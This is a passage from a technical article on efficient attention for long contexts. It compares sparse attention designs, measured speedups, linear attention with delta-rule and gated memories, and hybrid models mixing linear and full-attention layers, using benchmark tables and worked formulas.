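| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 75.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 |
| EgoSchema (video) | 29.6 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
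| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model that was sparse from the start scored lower than full attention on only six of 30 benchmarks, by at most 1.1 points. It had slightly higher prediction error on three of four sets of agent tasks. The converted model was worse than full attention on 15 of the 30 benchmarks, equal on one and better on 14. Some of the first model's gains, such as 12.8 points on a test about web pages, look too large to come from attention alone, so differences of a few points in either direction may be chance.

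After another 140 billion tokens of training on long texts, the converted model roughly matched full attention at 128,000 tokens. It scored 72.1 on RULER, compared with 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 on a second benchmark, HELMET, compared with 46.5. Its clearest loss was 2.1 points on HELMET's tasks of retrieving and ranking documents. Lai and colleagues leave closing the remaining retrieval gap to future work. These tests used far fewer than the million tokens at which the savings are largest.

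### Adding sparsity to a finished model

DeepSeek also converted a trained model, V3.1-Terminus, from full to sparse attention. After the warm-up, it trained the new model, V3.2, with sparse attention for 944 billion tokens. An experimental release, V3.2-Exp, performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus on standard benchmarks and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. But V3.2-Exp had also trained on far more data, which could have hidden a small loss from sparsity.

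Yuan and colleagues argue that sparse attention works best if a model trains with it from the start. They compared several sparse methods on LongBench, limiting each to 2,560 tokens per query. Native Sparse Attention, which is used from the start of training, scored 0.469, above the 0.437 of full attention. Exact-Top scored 0.423. It computes full attention first and then keeps the tokens with the highest weights, so it saves no computation, but it shows what a perfect indexer could achieve in a model not trained for sparse attention. Quest, which estimates each block's importance from the range of its keys, scored 0.392.

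Training with sparsity from the start also saves compute, but less than the figures for long texts suggest. Developers do much of their pretraining on short texts, and MiniMax's formula gives only a 1.9-fold saving at 8,192 tokens. The savings matter more in later training on long documents and long chains of thought.

Zhou and colleagues found that an already trained model can need very little adaptation to use sparse attention. Their method, RTPurbo, relies on most attention heads reading mainly nearby text. To find the heads that read further back, they put the same passage at both ends of a long document and measured how strongly each head attended from the second copy to the first. They classed the top 15% as retrieval heads. The rest keep only the first four tokens and a local window of 8,192 tokens.

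In decoding, each retrieval head has an indexer that compares vectors of just 16 numbers. It keeps as many blocks as it needs to cover an estimated 90% of the attention weight. Zhou and colleagues first trained only the indexers, then trained the whole model for about 600 steps to match its original predictions. They tested long-context retrieval on a coding version of the model Qwen3-30B and mathematics on a reasoning version:

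| Method | RULER, 64,000 tokens | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| RTPurbo | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| RTPurbo, fixed 4,096 tokens per query | 70.5 | 80.0 |
| RazorAttention, no training | 85.1 | not tested |
| SnapKV, no training | 75.8 | 43.3 |
| Quest, no training | 70.6 | 46.7 |

The gap between 26 correct answers and 13 or 14 is large, even though the AIME has only 30 problems. RazorAttention nearly matches RTPurbo on RULER because it leaves full attention in the retrieval heads, which suggests that those heads retrieve most of the distant information. The fixed budget of 4,096 tokens did badly here, while DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models work with 2,048. Those models trained under that limit for hundreds of billions of tokens, so they could learn to concentrate the relevant information.

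Sparse attention methods that need no training can compensate by reading more tokens. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui, 2026) groups similar keys from anywhere in a prompt into blocks of about 2,048 tokens. Each query reads a sixteenth of the text. At a length of one million tokens, that is 65,536 tokens, 32 times as many as the trained designs read. At that length, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 73.9 on five RULER tasks, compared with 73.2 for full attention, but a model with 4 billion weights fell from 63.2 with full attention to 55.2. The larger model's score also fell, from 0.564 to 0.504, on a different retrieval test at 512,000 tokens.

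### Why the measured speedups are smaller

At a million tokens, MiniMax's sparse attention performs 28.4 times fewer operations than full attention. On H800 chips, Lai and colleagues measured speedups of 14.2 times in prefill and 7.6 times in decoding.

During prefill, sparse attention loses time on work that full attention doesn't need. The program has to rank the blocks, list the queries that selected each one, gather those queries and merge the partial results. The work is also uneven. For example, nearly every query selects the first block, so the program has to divide that block's queries among many processors. Full attention reads memory in a regular order, and the programs that compute it, such as FlashAttention, have had years of tuning.

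Decoding speed depends mainly on how much memory the chip reads. In MiniMax's test model, full attention reads 1,024 numbers per token in each layer. The sparse version reads those numbers for only 2,048 tokens, but it also reads an index key for every token. If each key holds 128 numbers at the same precision, total reading falls by a factor of 7.9 at a million tokens, and the reduction approaches a factor of 8 for longer texts. The measured speedup of 7.6 is close to this. Sparse attention doesn't shrink the KV cache, because a later query may select any token. The index keys would make the cache about an eighth larger.

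Speedups for attention alone also overstate the gain for a whole model. Yuan and colleagues estimate that attention takes 70 to 80% of decoding time at 64,000 tokens. If it takes 75%, making attention 11.6 times as fast makes the whole model only 3.2 times as fast. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the speed of whole models, including the time spent building the blocks, with full attention in only a quarter of the layers. Prefill was 2.9 to 3.0 times as fast at a million tokens, and decoding was 1.7 to 2.0 times as fast at 512,000.

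Batista and colleagues found a similar pattern with their training-free method, which changes only decoding. On three models with up to 397 billion weights, it was about 1.2 times as fast as the unmodified model at 64,000 tokens and 2.1 to 2.2 times as fast at 256,000. At short lengths it was slower, because selecting tokens took more time than it saved on attention. In Qwen3.5-27B, loading the weights took 19 of the 47 milliseconds per token at 64,000 tokens, and sparse attention can't reduce that time.

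RTPurbo's speedups at a million tokens, 9.4-fold in prefill and 2.0-fold in decoding, are for a single attention layer. Its retrieval heads still use full attention in prefill. If they make up 15% of the layer's heads, the arithmetic can fall by at most 6.7-fold, so either the measured layer must have had fewer of them or the code must be faster than the FlashAttention-2 baseline for other reasons.

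The indexer itself takes much of the computing time at long context lengths. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which uses full attention, with V3.2 during prefill at 128,000 tokens. Attention takes 91% of a layer's time in R1. In V3.2, scoring and selecting tokens takes 47%, and attention to the selected tokens takes 24%. If the rest of the layer takes equally long in both models, V3.2's layer is about three times as fast. To reduce the indexer's share of the time, newer designs compress the keys it scans or reuse its selections.

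## Compressing the past and making the search cheaper

In DeepSeek's V3.2, every layer has an indexer that compares each query with one key per earlier token. DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, shortens the list of keys by merging neighbouring tokens before the search. Its successor V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, also lets many layers share one cache and one selection. Other groups have tried to avoid reading the whole list.

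### Merging tokens in DeepSeek-V4

V4-Pro has 61 layers of two kinds, which alternate after the first two layers. Compressed Sparse Attention layers merge every 4 tokens into one cache entry, then use an indexer to select among the entries. Heavily Compressed Attention layers merge every 128 tokens, which leaves so few entries that each query can attend to all of them without an indexer.

Merging is a learned weighted average. From the vector of each token *j*, the layer computes an entry $C_j$ of 512 numbers and a vector $Z_j$ of 512 scores, one for each number in the entry. In the layers that merge 128 tokens, the merged entry for block *i* is

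$$C_i^{\text{comp}}=\sum_{j\in\text{block }i}S_j\odot C_j,\qquad S_j=\frac{\exp(Z_j+B_j)}{\sum_{k\in\text{block }i}\exp(Z_k+B_k)}$$

Here $B_j$ is a learned adjustment for the token's place in the block, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Each of the 512 numbers has its own weights, so a merged entry can take different numbers from different tokens. Suppose a block contains "the", with the entry (1, 0), and "cat", with (0, 1). If "the" scores 2 higher for the first number and "cat" scores 2 higher for the second, the higher-scoring token gets a weight of 0.88 each time and the other gets 0.12. The merged entry is then (0.88, 0.88), whereas a plain average would be (0.5, 0.5).

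The layers that merge 4 tokens average over eight: the block's own four and the four before them. They use separate learned matrices for the two groups, marked *a* and *b*:

$$C_i^{\text{comp}}=\sum_{j\in\text{block }i}S^a_j\odot C^a_j+\sum_{j\in\text{block }i-1}S^b_j\odot C^b_j$$

For each number, the eight weights sum to one. Neighbouring entries overlap, but there is still only one entry for every four tokens.

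The same procedure gives each block *s* an index key $K_s$. For the query at token *t*, the indexer scores the block as

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}\left(q^I_{t,h}\cdot K_s\right)$$

This is V3.2's formula, with *h* for the indexer's heads and *s* for a block instead of a token. The layer then attends to the 1,024 highest-scoring entries, or 512 in the smaller V4-Flash. Each entry serves as both key and value, and all query heads share it.

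A query can't attend to the merged entry for its own block, because that entry would include later tokens. Both kinds of layer therefore also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed, which are often the most relevant. A learned term in the softmax's denominator lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one, so when no token is useful, the head doesn't have to put the remaining weight on an attention sink.

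The table shows the work for one query in V4-Pro after 1,048,576 tokens, calculated from the settings in *DeepSeek-V4*.

| Per layer | Merging 4 tokens | Merging 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the indexer scores | 262,144 | none |
| Entries attention reads, including the window | 1,152 | 8,320 |
| Operations in the indexer | 4.3 billion | none |
| Operations in attention | 0.3 billion | 2.2 billion |

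Even with a quarter as many keys to scan, the indexer performs 14 times as many operations as the attention it selects keys for. Each operation takes little compute, though, because the indexer works with 4-bit numbers.

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, although it uses more weights per token. V4-Flash, which uses fewer weights per token than V3.2, needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. DeepSeek calculated these figures rather than timing the models, and it counted a low-precision operation as less compute than a higher-precision one. It also estimates that V4's cache is about 2% the size of the cache in a model that uses grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads. With 61 layers, such a model would store about 250 KB per token, so V4-Pro stores about 5 KB per token, or 5 GB for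 a million tokens.

### Sharing caches and selections across layers

Each of V4's compressed layers still has its own cache, and about half of them run their own indexer. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but only four build a cache for the whole text (DeepSeek, 2026). The first two layers attend only within a window. The other 34 each reuse one of those four caches, and most of them also reuse another layer's selection.

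| Layers | Cache for the whole text | Selection of 512 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none, only a window | none |
| 3–20, in three groups of six | first layer of each group builds one, merging every 2 tokens | first layer scans the whole cache, the other five reuse its selection |
| 21–24 | first layer builds one, without merging | first layer scans the whole cache, the other three reuse its selection |
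| 25–40, in four groups of four | all reuse the cache from layer 21 | first layer of each group searches a shortlist, the other three reuse its selection |

Layers that share a selection can still extract different information from it, because each has its own queries. Each layer also keeps its own window of 128 recent tokens.

The shortlist comes from the indexer in layer 21, which scores every earlier token. It selects 512 tokens for its own use. It also divides the text into blocks of 8 tokens, ranks the blocks by their highest-scoring token, and keeps the best 2,048. The four later indexers search only these 16,384 candidates, so their work stops growing with the length of the text. DeepSeek applied the same restriction during the last phase of training, so the later indexers learned to work with the shortlist.

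The first 20 layers form what DeepSeek calls a causal encoder, and the last 20 a decoder. In an ordinary transformer, layer *l* computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so every token of the prompt has to pass through the whole stack. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder's cache comes from the output of layer 20, written $H_{20}$:

$$C_l=H_{20}\,W_l^{KV},\qquad l>20$$

Most of the prompt can therefore skip the decoder, which nearly halves the computation in prefill. Only the last 128 tokens go through the decoder, to fill its windows. The model uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill and 16 billion in decoding. This suits agents, which read far more text than they write.

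Sharing and 4-bit storage reduce the cache for the whole text to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. Each entry takes 288 bytes with its scaling factors, and its index key takes another 68, for a total of 356. The cache of layer 21 has one entry per token, and each of the three encoder caches has one for every two tokens, so the total per token is 356 × 2.5 = 890 bytes. A million tokens take about 0.9 GB, compared with 389 GB in the earlier 95-layer example with grouped-query attention.

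By DeepSeek's count, decoding one token takes only a quarter more operations at a million tokens of context than at 4,000. Nearly all of the increase comes from the indexers that still scan the whole context. One, in layer 21, covers every token, and three in the encoder cover one entry per two tokens. The operations they need per token would keep growing in proportion to the context length, so prefill remains quadratic.

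The windows cause a separate problem for agents. An agent may return to the same conversation many times, and storing the cache between calls avoids repeating the prefill. In V4, the window entries made up nearly half of this stored cache. Rebuilding them exactly instead of storing them takes a lot of computation, because each layer's window depends on the windows below it. In a 40-layer model with windows of 128 tokens, that means processing 5,120 tokens again. V4.1-Flash processes only the last 128, which gives an approximate result. DeepSeek found that this made almost no difference to the answers. V4.1-Flash's long-term storage is about an eighth of V4-Flash's.

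DeepSeek reports that before post-training, V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total weights. But V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, and on better data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sharing reduces quality. V4.1-Flash also used sparse attention from the start of training, whereas V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion tokens.

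Meituan, a Chinese technology company, shares selections more cautiously: in its LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse model, described in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), two layers share each selection. Each query reads up to 2,048 tokens, including the 1,024 most recent and 16 attention sinks. Meituan converted the model from full to sparse attention partway through training, when it extended the training texts to 128,000 tokens, and then extended them to a million.

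### Searching groups of similar keys

Merging tokens or sharing selections reduces the computation in the search only by a constant factor, so the search still takes up almost all the time when the context is long enough. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai et al., 2026) reports timings for a sparse layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose indexer already scans only one key per four tokens. At 10 million tokens, indexing took 98% of the layer's prefill time.

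Grouping keys by content instead of position can shorten the list further. The average of eight consecutive keys may resemble none of them, which is how MoBA's averages can hide a relevant token. If the keys in a group are similar, their average represents each of them fairly well.

*LongCat Recall Sparse Attention* (Zhang, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) describes such a method, developed at Meituan. For every 1,024 tokens, the program finds two index keys that point in very different directions, sorts the rest by which of the two they resemble more, and splits the list in half. It repeats this until each group has eight keys, then stores eight groups on each page. It compares each new query with every group's centre, which is the average of its keys, and ranks each page by its best-matching group. It then scores the individual keys on the best pages, along with those of recent tokens and the first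 64 tokens, and selects 2,048 tokens.

With the same number of pages, grouping by direction captured 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points more of the attention weight on distant tokens than grouping by position. Ranking pages by the average of their groups instead of by their best group lost 4.2 points at a million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with V3.2's form of sparse attention on Nvidia H20 chips. At 64,000 tokens, their method selected keys 1.7 times as fast and ran the whole model 1.1 times as fast. At about a million tokens, the speedups were 4.7 times and 1.9 to 2.0 times. In two small models, with 4 and 7 billion weights, the two methods' average scores over ten tasks differed by less than 0.1 points. The new method compares each query with one centre per eight keys, so the scan is shorter but still grows with the length of the text.

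Kubicek and colleagues, at the company Prefrontal AI and ETH Zurich, also group keys by similarity. Their method can be added to an already trained model. It projects each key to 64 numbers, sums every four consecutive keys, and clusters the results within stretches of 512 tokens, with about eight tokens per cluster on average. The researchers trained only the projections, to imitate the model's attention weights. This took 352 million tokens, compared with 2.1 billion for V3.2's indexer warm-up.

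They tested the method on GLM-5.3-Flash and on Qwen-3.8-27B, which has full attention in some of its layers. At 10 million tokens, a layer of GLM-5.3-Flash was 22.7 times as fast in prefill and 4.6 times as fast in decoding as with its own sparse attention. A layer of Qwen-3.8-27B was 72.4 and 42.5 times as fast as with full attention. The gains for the whole model, on eight H200 chips and one request at a time, were much smaller:

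| Model and length | Time to first token, original | With Latent Sparse Attention | Speedup per later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B, 512,000 | 22 s | 21 s | 0.87× |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, 1 million | 65 s | 43 s | 1.00× |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, 10 million | 4,582 s | 498 s | 2.87× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 512,000 | 8.5 s | 8.3 s | 1.01× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 1 million | 18 s | 17 s | 1.06× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 10 million | 452 s | 202 s | 2.10× |

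At the lengths current models officially support, the method hardly helps a model that already has sparse attention. The GLM results also depend on how the program divides the work. In a second arrangement, where the original was much slower, the time to first token at 10 million tokens fell by a factor of 5.8.

All of these results come from a version that compares the query with every centre. A second version avoids this by arranging the clusters in a tree, where each higher level combines about four groups from the level below. The search starts at the top and keeps the best 2,048 groups at each level, so it scores roughly 8,000 centres per level, plus some that are not yet in the tree. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the context length, so prefill takes on the order of *T* log *T* steps for *T* tokens instead of *T*².

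The search misses a relevant key if any group above it scores too low. On Qwen-3.8-27B, the tree was about as accurate as the full scan of centres, but on GLM-5.3-Flash it scored 55.8 on RULER at 10 million tokens, compared with 66.8 for the full scan. Kubicek and colleagues expect the tree to become faster in prefill only beyond 10 million tokens, and in decoding a single request from about 5 million. Training the whole model further might recover the lost accuracy, but they have not tried it.

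### Subquadratic's 12-million-token model

The company Subquadratic claims to have gone further than tree search. Its *Introducing SubQ* announced a research model that accepts up to 12 million tokens. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* (Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues) later described a model in which selection, retrieval and attention all take work proportional to the length of the text. The search for a single query would then take the same amount of work after 12 million tokens as after 12,000. The report doesn't disclose how the selection works, so readers can't check this claim against the method.

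The model was trained mostly on texts of a million tokens and never on more than two million. In 50 tests with one fact planted in about 12 million tokens, it found the fact 98% of the time. This shows that the selection can find an exact match at that length, but finding one fact is much easier than combining many.

Ramirez and colleagues compared their method's speed with that of full attention, not sparse attention with an indexer. At a million tokens on an H100, one layer took 0.97 seconds with their method and 54 seconds with FlashAttention-2, an older program for computing full attention. We can't tell from this 56-fold speedup whether the method avoids the scan, because Zhang and colleagues measured a 35.6-fold speedup over full attention at the same length with a method that still scans.

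Some of the figures for full attention are also inconsistent. Ramirez and colleagues give 252 quadrillion operations for one layer at a million tokens. Completing these in the reported 54 seconds would take 4.7 quadrillion operations per second, more than four times what an H100 can do with 16-bit numbers, so the operation count and the timing must describe different calculations.

After SubQ's launch, the AI engineer Will Depue argued that it was probably an existing open model retrained with sparse attention, and that its speed and scaling figures weren't obviously consistent, according to the website Noqta. He was right about the origin of at least one version. Ramirez and colleagues write that they made SubQ-1.1-Small by converting an open-weight model with a context of 262,000 tokens.

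The model that Subquadratic offered customers at launch accepts one million tokens, not 12 million. On MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find and combine several pieces of information in a long text, Subquadratic reports a score of 65.9 for this production model and 83 for the research model. A third party verified only the production model's score.

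## Replacing most attention layers with a fixed-size memory

Sparse attention reads only part of the KV cache, but the cache keeps growing with the text. Linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size matrix and adds each token's information to it, so the millionth token takes no more work or memory than the tenth. The matrix can't hold every detail of a long text, so designers usually combine linear layers with a smaller number of full-attention layers.

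### Attention as a running sum

In full attention, the weight of token *i* depends on the exponential of $q_t\cdot k_i$. Splitting this exponential into a part for the query and a part for the key would take vectors of infinite length, so the model has to store every key until the query arrives. Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the division that makes the weights sum to one. We can then rearrange the sum:

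$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\,q_t$$

The bracket no longer contains the query. Each term $v_ik_i^{\top}$ is a matrix with one row per entry of the value and one column per entry of the key. The model only has to store the sum of these matrices, *S*, which it updates with every token:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_tq_t$$

For the earlier example of "the", "cat" and "sat", the memory after three tokens is

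$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1&0\\2&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by the query of "sat", (1, 1, 1, 1), gives (2, 4). We get the same result by weighting the three values by their dot products, which were 2, 4 and 0. A normalisation step then rescales the output.

If each key and value has 128 numbers, the matrix has 16,384 entries per head, however long the text is. That is as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens contain.

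Older recurrent networks also had a memory of fixed size, but they had to process training texts one token at a time. Linear attention avoids this by dividing the text into chunks. If a chunk starts after position *c*, the output for a token in it is

$$o_t=S_cq_t+\sum_{c<i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The chip can compute this for all tokens in the chunk at once, and only the matrix has to pass from one chunk to the next.

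### Interference and the delta rule

Suppose a model reads a computer program in which the variable `count` is 10 and `counter` is 5. It stores the numbers under two similar keys, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Because each value is a single number, the memory has only one row:

$$S=10\times(1,0)+5\times(0.6,0.8)=(13,4)$$

Reading it with the key for `count` gives 13 instead of 10. The extra 3 is the other value, 5, times the dot product of the two keys, 0.6. *Kimi K3*, a technical walkthrough of Kimi K3's design, explains that this leakage disappears only if the keys are perpendicular, and that keys with 128 entries can point in at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions. Full attention stores the two keys separately, and its exponential can put nearly all the weight on the better match.

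A running sum also can't replace a value. If the program later sets `count` to 20, the model adds 20 to the 13 already stored, and reading `count` gives 33.

DeltaNet fixes this with the delta rule. Before writing, the layer reads what the memory already returns for the key, then writes only the difference:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\left(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t\right)k_t^{\top}=S_{t-1}\left(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top}\right)+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$$

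The model computes the writing strength $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. A strength of 0 leaves the old value unchanged, and a strength of 1 fully replaces it if the key has length one. The table shows what each memory returns, using a strength of 1 for the delta rule.

| After the program sets | Running sum: `count` | Running sum: `counter` | Delta rule: `count` | Delta rule: `counter` |
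|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` = 10, `counter` = 5 | 13 | 11 | 9.4 | 5 |
| `count` = 20 | 33 | 23 | 20 | 11.4 |

The delta rule always stores the latest write correctly, but it also changes the values stored under similar keys. For example, changing `count` to 20 also moves `counter` from 5 to 11.4.

### Forgetting gates

The delta rule removes an old value only when a similar key comes up again. Text that the model no longer needs therefore stays in the memory and interferes with everything after it. Gated DeltaNet adds a gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole memory before each write:

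$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}\left(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top}\right)+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$$

With a constant gate of 0.99, about 37% of an entry remains after 100 tokens, and with 0.999 that much remains after 1,000. The model computes a new gate for each token, so it can keep the memory through a long function and clear it at the start of a new file.

One gate per head makes everything in that head's memory fade at the same rate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each column of the matrix its own gate:

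$$S_t=S_{t-1}\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\left(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top}\right)+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a vector with one number per entry of the key, and Diag places these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. Some columns can keep their contents for thousands of tokens while others lose theirs within a few.

The gates also provide information about word order. An old entry has passed through more gates than a recent one, so its strength partly reflects how far back it is. Moonshot's hybrid model, Kimi Linear, therefore uses no position encoding in its full-attention layers.

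### Mamba and test-time training

Mamba, from 2023, reached a similar design from a different direction. It builds on state space models, which engineers use to describe systems whose internal state *h* changes in response to an input *x*:

$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t$$

In earlier language models of this type, *A*, *B* and *C* were the same for every token. Mamba computes *B*, *C* and the rate of decay from the current token, so it can store important tokens and ignore others. Its successor, Mamba-2, simplifies *A* to a single number per head. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, write its update in the same notation as the others:

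$$S_t=\gamma_tS_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$$

*B* is the key, *C* the query and *x* the value. Mamba-2 thus keeps a running sum with a forgetting gate, but lacks the delta rule's correction. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the delta-rule designs in tiny two-layer models, which had to reverse a sequence, look up values by key, or track 64 stacks. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate on all three tasks, and Mamba-2 failed all of them.

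Test-time training layers treat the memory as a small model that keeps learning while it reads. The delta rule is already a simple case. If we measure the memory's error on the current token as

$$\tfrac12\left\lVert S\,k_t-v_t\right\rVert^2$$

then one step of gradient descent on *S*, with learning rate $\beta_t$, gives exactly the delta rule. Test-time training layers can replace the matrix with a small neural network and adjust its weights in the same way, even when a user is running the model. Ordinary training determines the network's starting weights and how the layer computes keys and values. A network can represent more complicated relations than a matrix can, but updating it takes more computation and is harder to do in parallel.

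### Why hybrids keep some full attention

The main reason to keep some attention layers is recall. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues trained three kinds of small model on short programs: a transformer, a linear model with only Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid. When the models had to look up one bit in a list, the transformer and the hybrid stayed perfect as the list grew, while the linear model got worse. When they had to follow a long series of updates to some variables, the linear model and the hybrid did almost perfectly, while the transformer quickly failed. A third task combined the two by using the updated variables as positions in the list, and only the hybrid solved it reliably. These results match the paper's proofs about what each kind of layer can compute.

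Large models that use only linear layers show the same weakness. On the retrieval benchmark RULER, Merrill and colleagues found that Falcon Mamba, with 7 billion weights, scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens, 23.8 at 16,000 and 4.7 at 32,000. Olmo Hybrid, which has full attention in a quarter of its layers, scored 92.7, 90.0 and 86.4 at the same lengths. The two models had different training data, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

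Retrieval can fail in short texts too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites unreliable retrieval as a reason to keep attention layers. Its target is for a linear model to match a transformer with about 4,000 tokens of background text. The paper's accuracy tests can't show whether linear layers fail to store a fact or fail to read it back. Even with attention, none of the hybrids in the study became reliable at two-hop reasoning, which means combining two facts to reach an answer.

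The remaining full-attention layers still need a cache that grows with context length and compute that grows with its square. If they make up a quarter of the layers, both fall by at most a factor of four compared with using full attention in every layer. Designers can also make these layers sparse, as Moonshot did in Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

### How many full-attention layers are enough

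Wang et al. trained 72 models to find out. Half had 340 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens, and half had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The models used six kinds of linear layer in various proportions, but the same training data and optimiser. Zhang et al. and Merrill et al. also varied the proportion of linear layers in their own designs, in models with up to roughly a billion active weights.

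| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Recall (Wang and colleagues), higher is better | Perplexity (Zhang and colleagues), lower is better | Bits per byte (Merrill and colleagues), lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only linear layers | 0.256 | – | 0.677 |
| 24 | 0.338 | – | – |
| 15 | – | 5.82 | – |
| 12 | 0.340 | – | – |
| 7 | – | 5.70 | 0.675 |
| 6 | 0.390 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.397 | 5.65 | 0.669 |
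| 1 | – | 5.66 | 0.674 |
| No linear layers | 0.423 | 5.77 | 0.682 |

The recall column is an average over four kinds of linear layer in the 1.3-billion-weight models. Perplexity and bits per byte both measure prediction error. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, the model without linear layers follows the design of Olmo 3, which uses sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers.

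The proportion of linear to full-attention layers has little effect on prediction error, and even a model with only linear layers predicts well. The proportion affects recall much more, so a developer who chose it by prediction error alone could end up with a model that can't find things in its own context. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six linear layers per full-attention layer, which makes the KV cache four to seven times smaller.

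The evidence for this exact range is weaker than it looks from the averages. With DeltaNet layers, recall was 0.417 at 24 to 1, 0.352 at 12 to 1 and 0.426 at 3 to 1, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences. Wang and colleagues write that moving from a ratio of 24 to 1 to one of 3 to 1 nearly doubles recall, but their averages rise by only 17%. All their models had a context of 2,048 tokens, far too short to strain a fixed-size memory as a codebase would.

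The kind of linear layer mattered at least as much. Gated DeltaNet at 3 to 1 and HGRN-2 at 6 to 1 both scored slightly above the transformer, with 0.436 and 0.434. HGRN-2 has no delta rule, but it gates each column separately and writes more into a column when it forgets more of it. Without attention layers, it recalled far less than Gated DeltaNet, 0.203 against 0.356, so a layer's performance alone doesn't predict how well it works in a hybrid. RetNet, whose gate is the same for every token, recalled almost nothing at any proportion. It has the same update as Lightning Attention, which MiniMax used before returning to full attention.

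The placement of the attention layers can matter too. Merrill and colleagues got slightly lower error by spreading them evenly than by concentrating them in the middle. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) argues that converting a trained transformer requires choosing carefully which layers keep full attention, because replacing a critical one may harm the model.

### Comparisons with larger models

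Kimi Linear has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every full-attention layer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a full-attention model that used latent attention throughout and a second hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet. All three models had the same overall architecture and 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active per token, and were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe.

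| Benchmark | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-context scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

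The paper's abstract states that Kimi Linear did better than full attention on every task, but full attention was ahead on three of the eight long-context scores. Kimi Linear's lead in the average also depended on position encoding. When Zhang and colleagues put rotary encoding back into the hybrid's full-attention layers, its average dropped to 51.8, just below that of full attention. On short texts, the hybrid scored similarly with and without rotary encoding.

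Kimi Linear also improved faster during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems when both models were trained with the same algorithm and settings. This is encouraging for long reasoning, though it was a single comparison.

At a million tokens, Kimi Linear used up to 75% less cache than a model with full attention. Its prefill was 2.9 times as fast, and its decoding throughput was up to 6 times as high. Throughput can improve more than fourfold because the smaller cache leaves room for more requests at once. Between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, prefill took about as long in both models.

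Ai2, a non-profit research institute, ran a comparison with more training data. It replaced the sliding-window layers in its 7-billion-weight model Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet and trained the resulting model, Olmo Hybrid, on 6 trillion tokens. The number of weights and the training speed stayed nearly the same. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's prediction error on web text with 35% fewer training tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer.

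Part of this gain may come from better data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* says the hybrid trained on the improved data mix of the larger Olmo 3 32B. The hybrid was also compared with a model that mostly uses attention windows of 4,096 tokens, so the result doesn't show how it would compare with a model with full attention in every layer.

After both models trained on longer texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. Both used YaRN to stretch their position encoding. Removing the hybrid's position encoding, rather than stretching it, raised its score to 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, 95.8 to 92.8.

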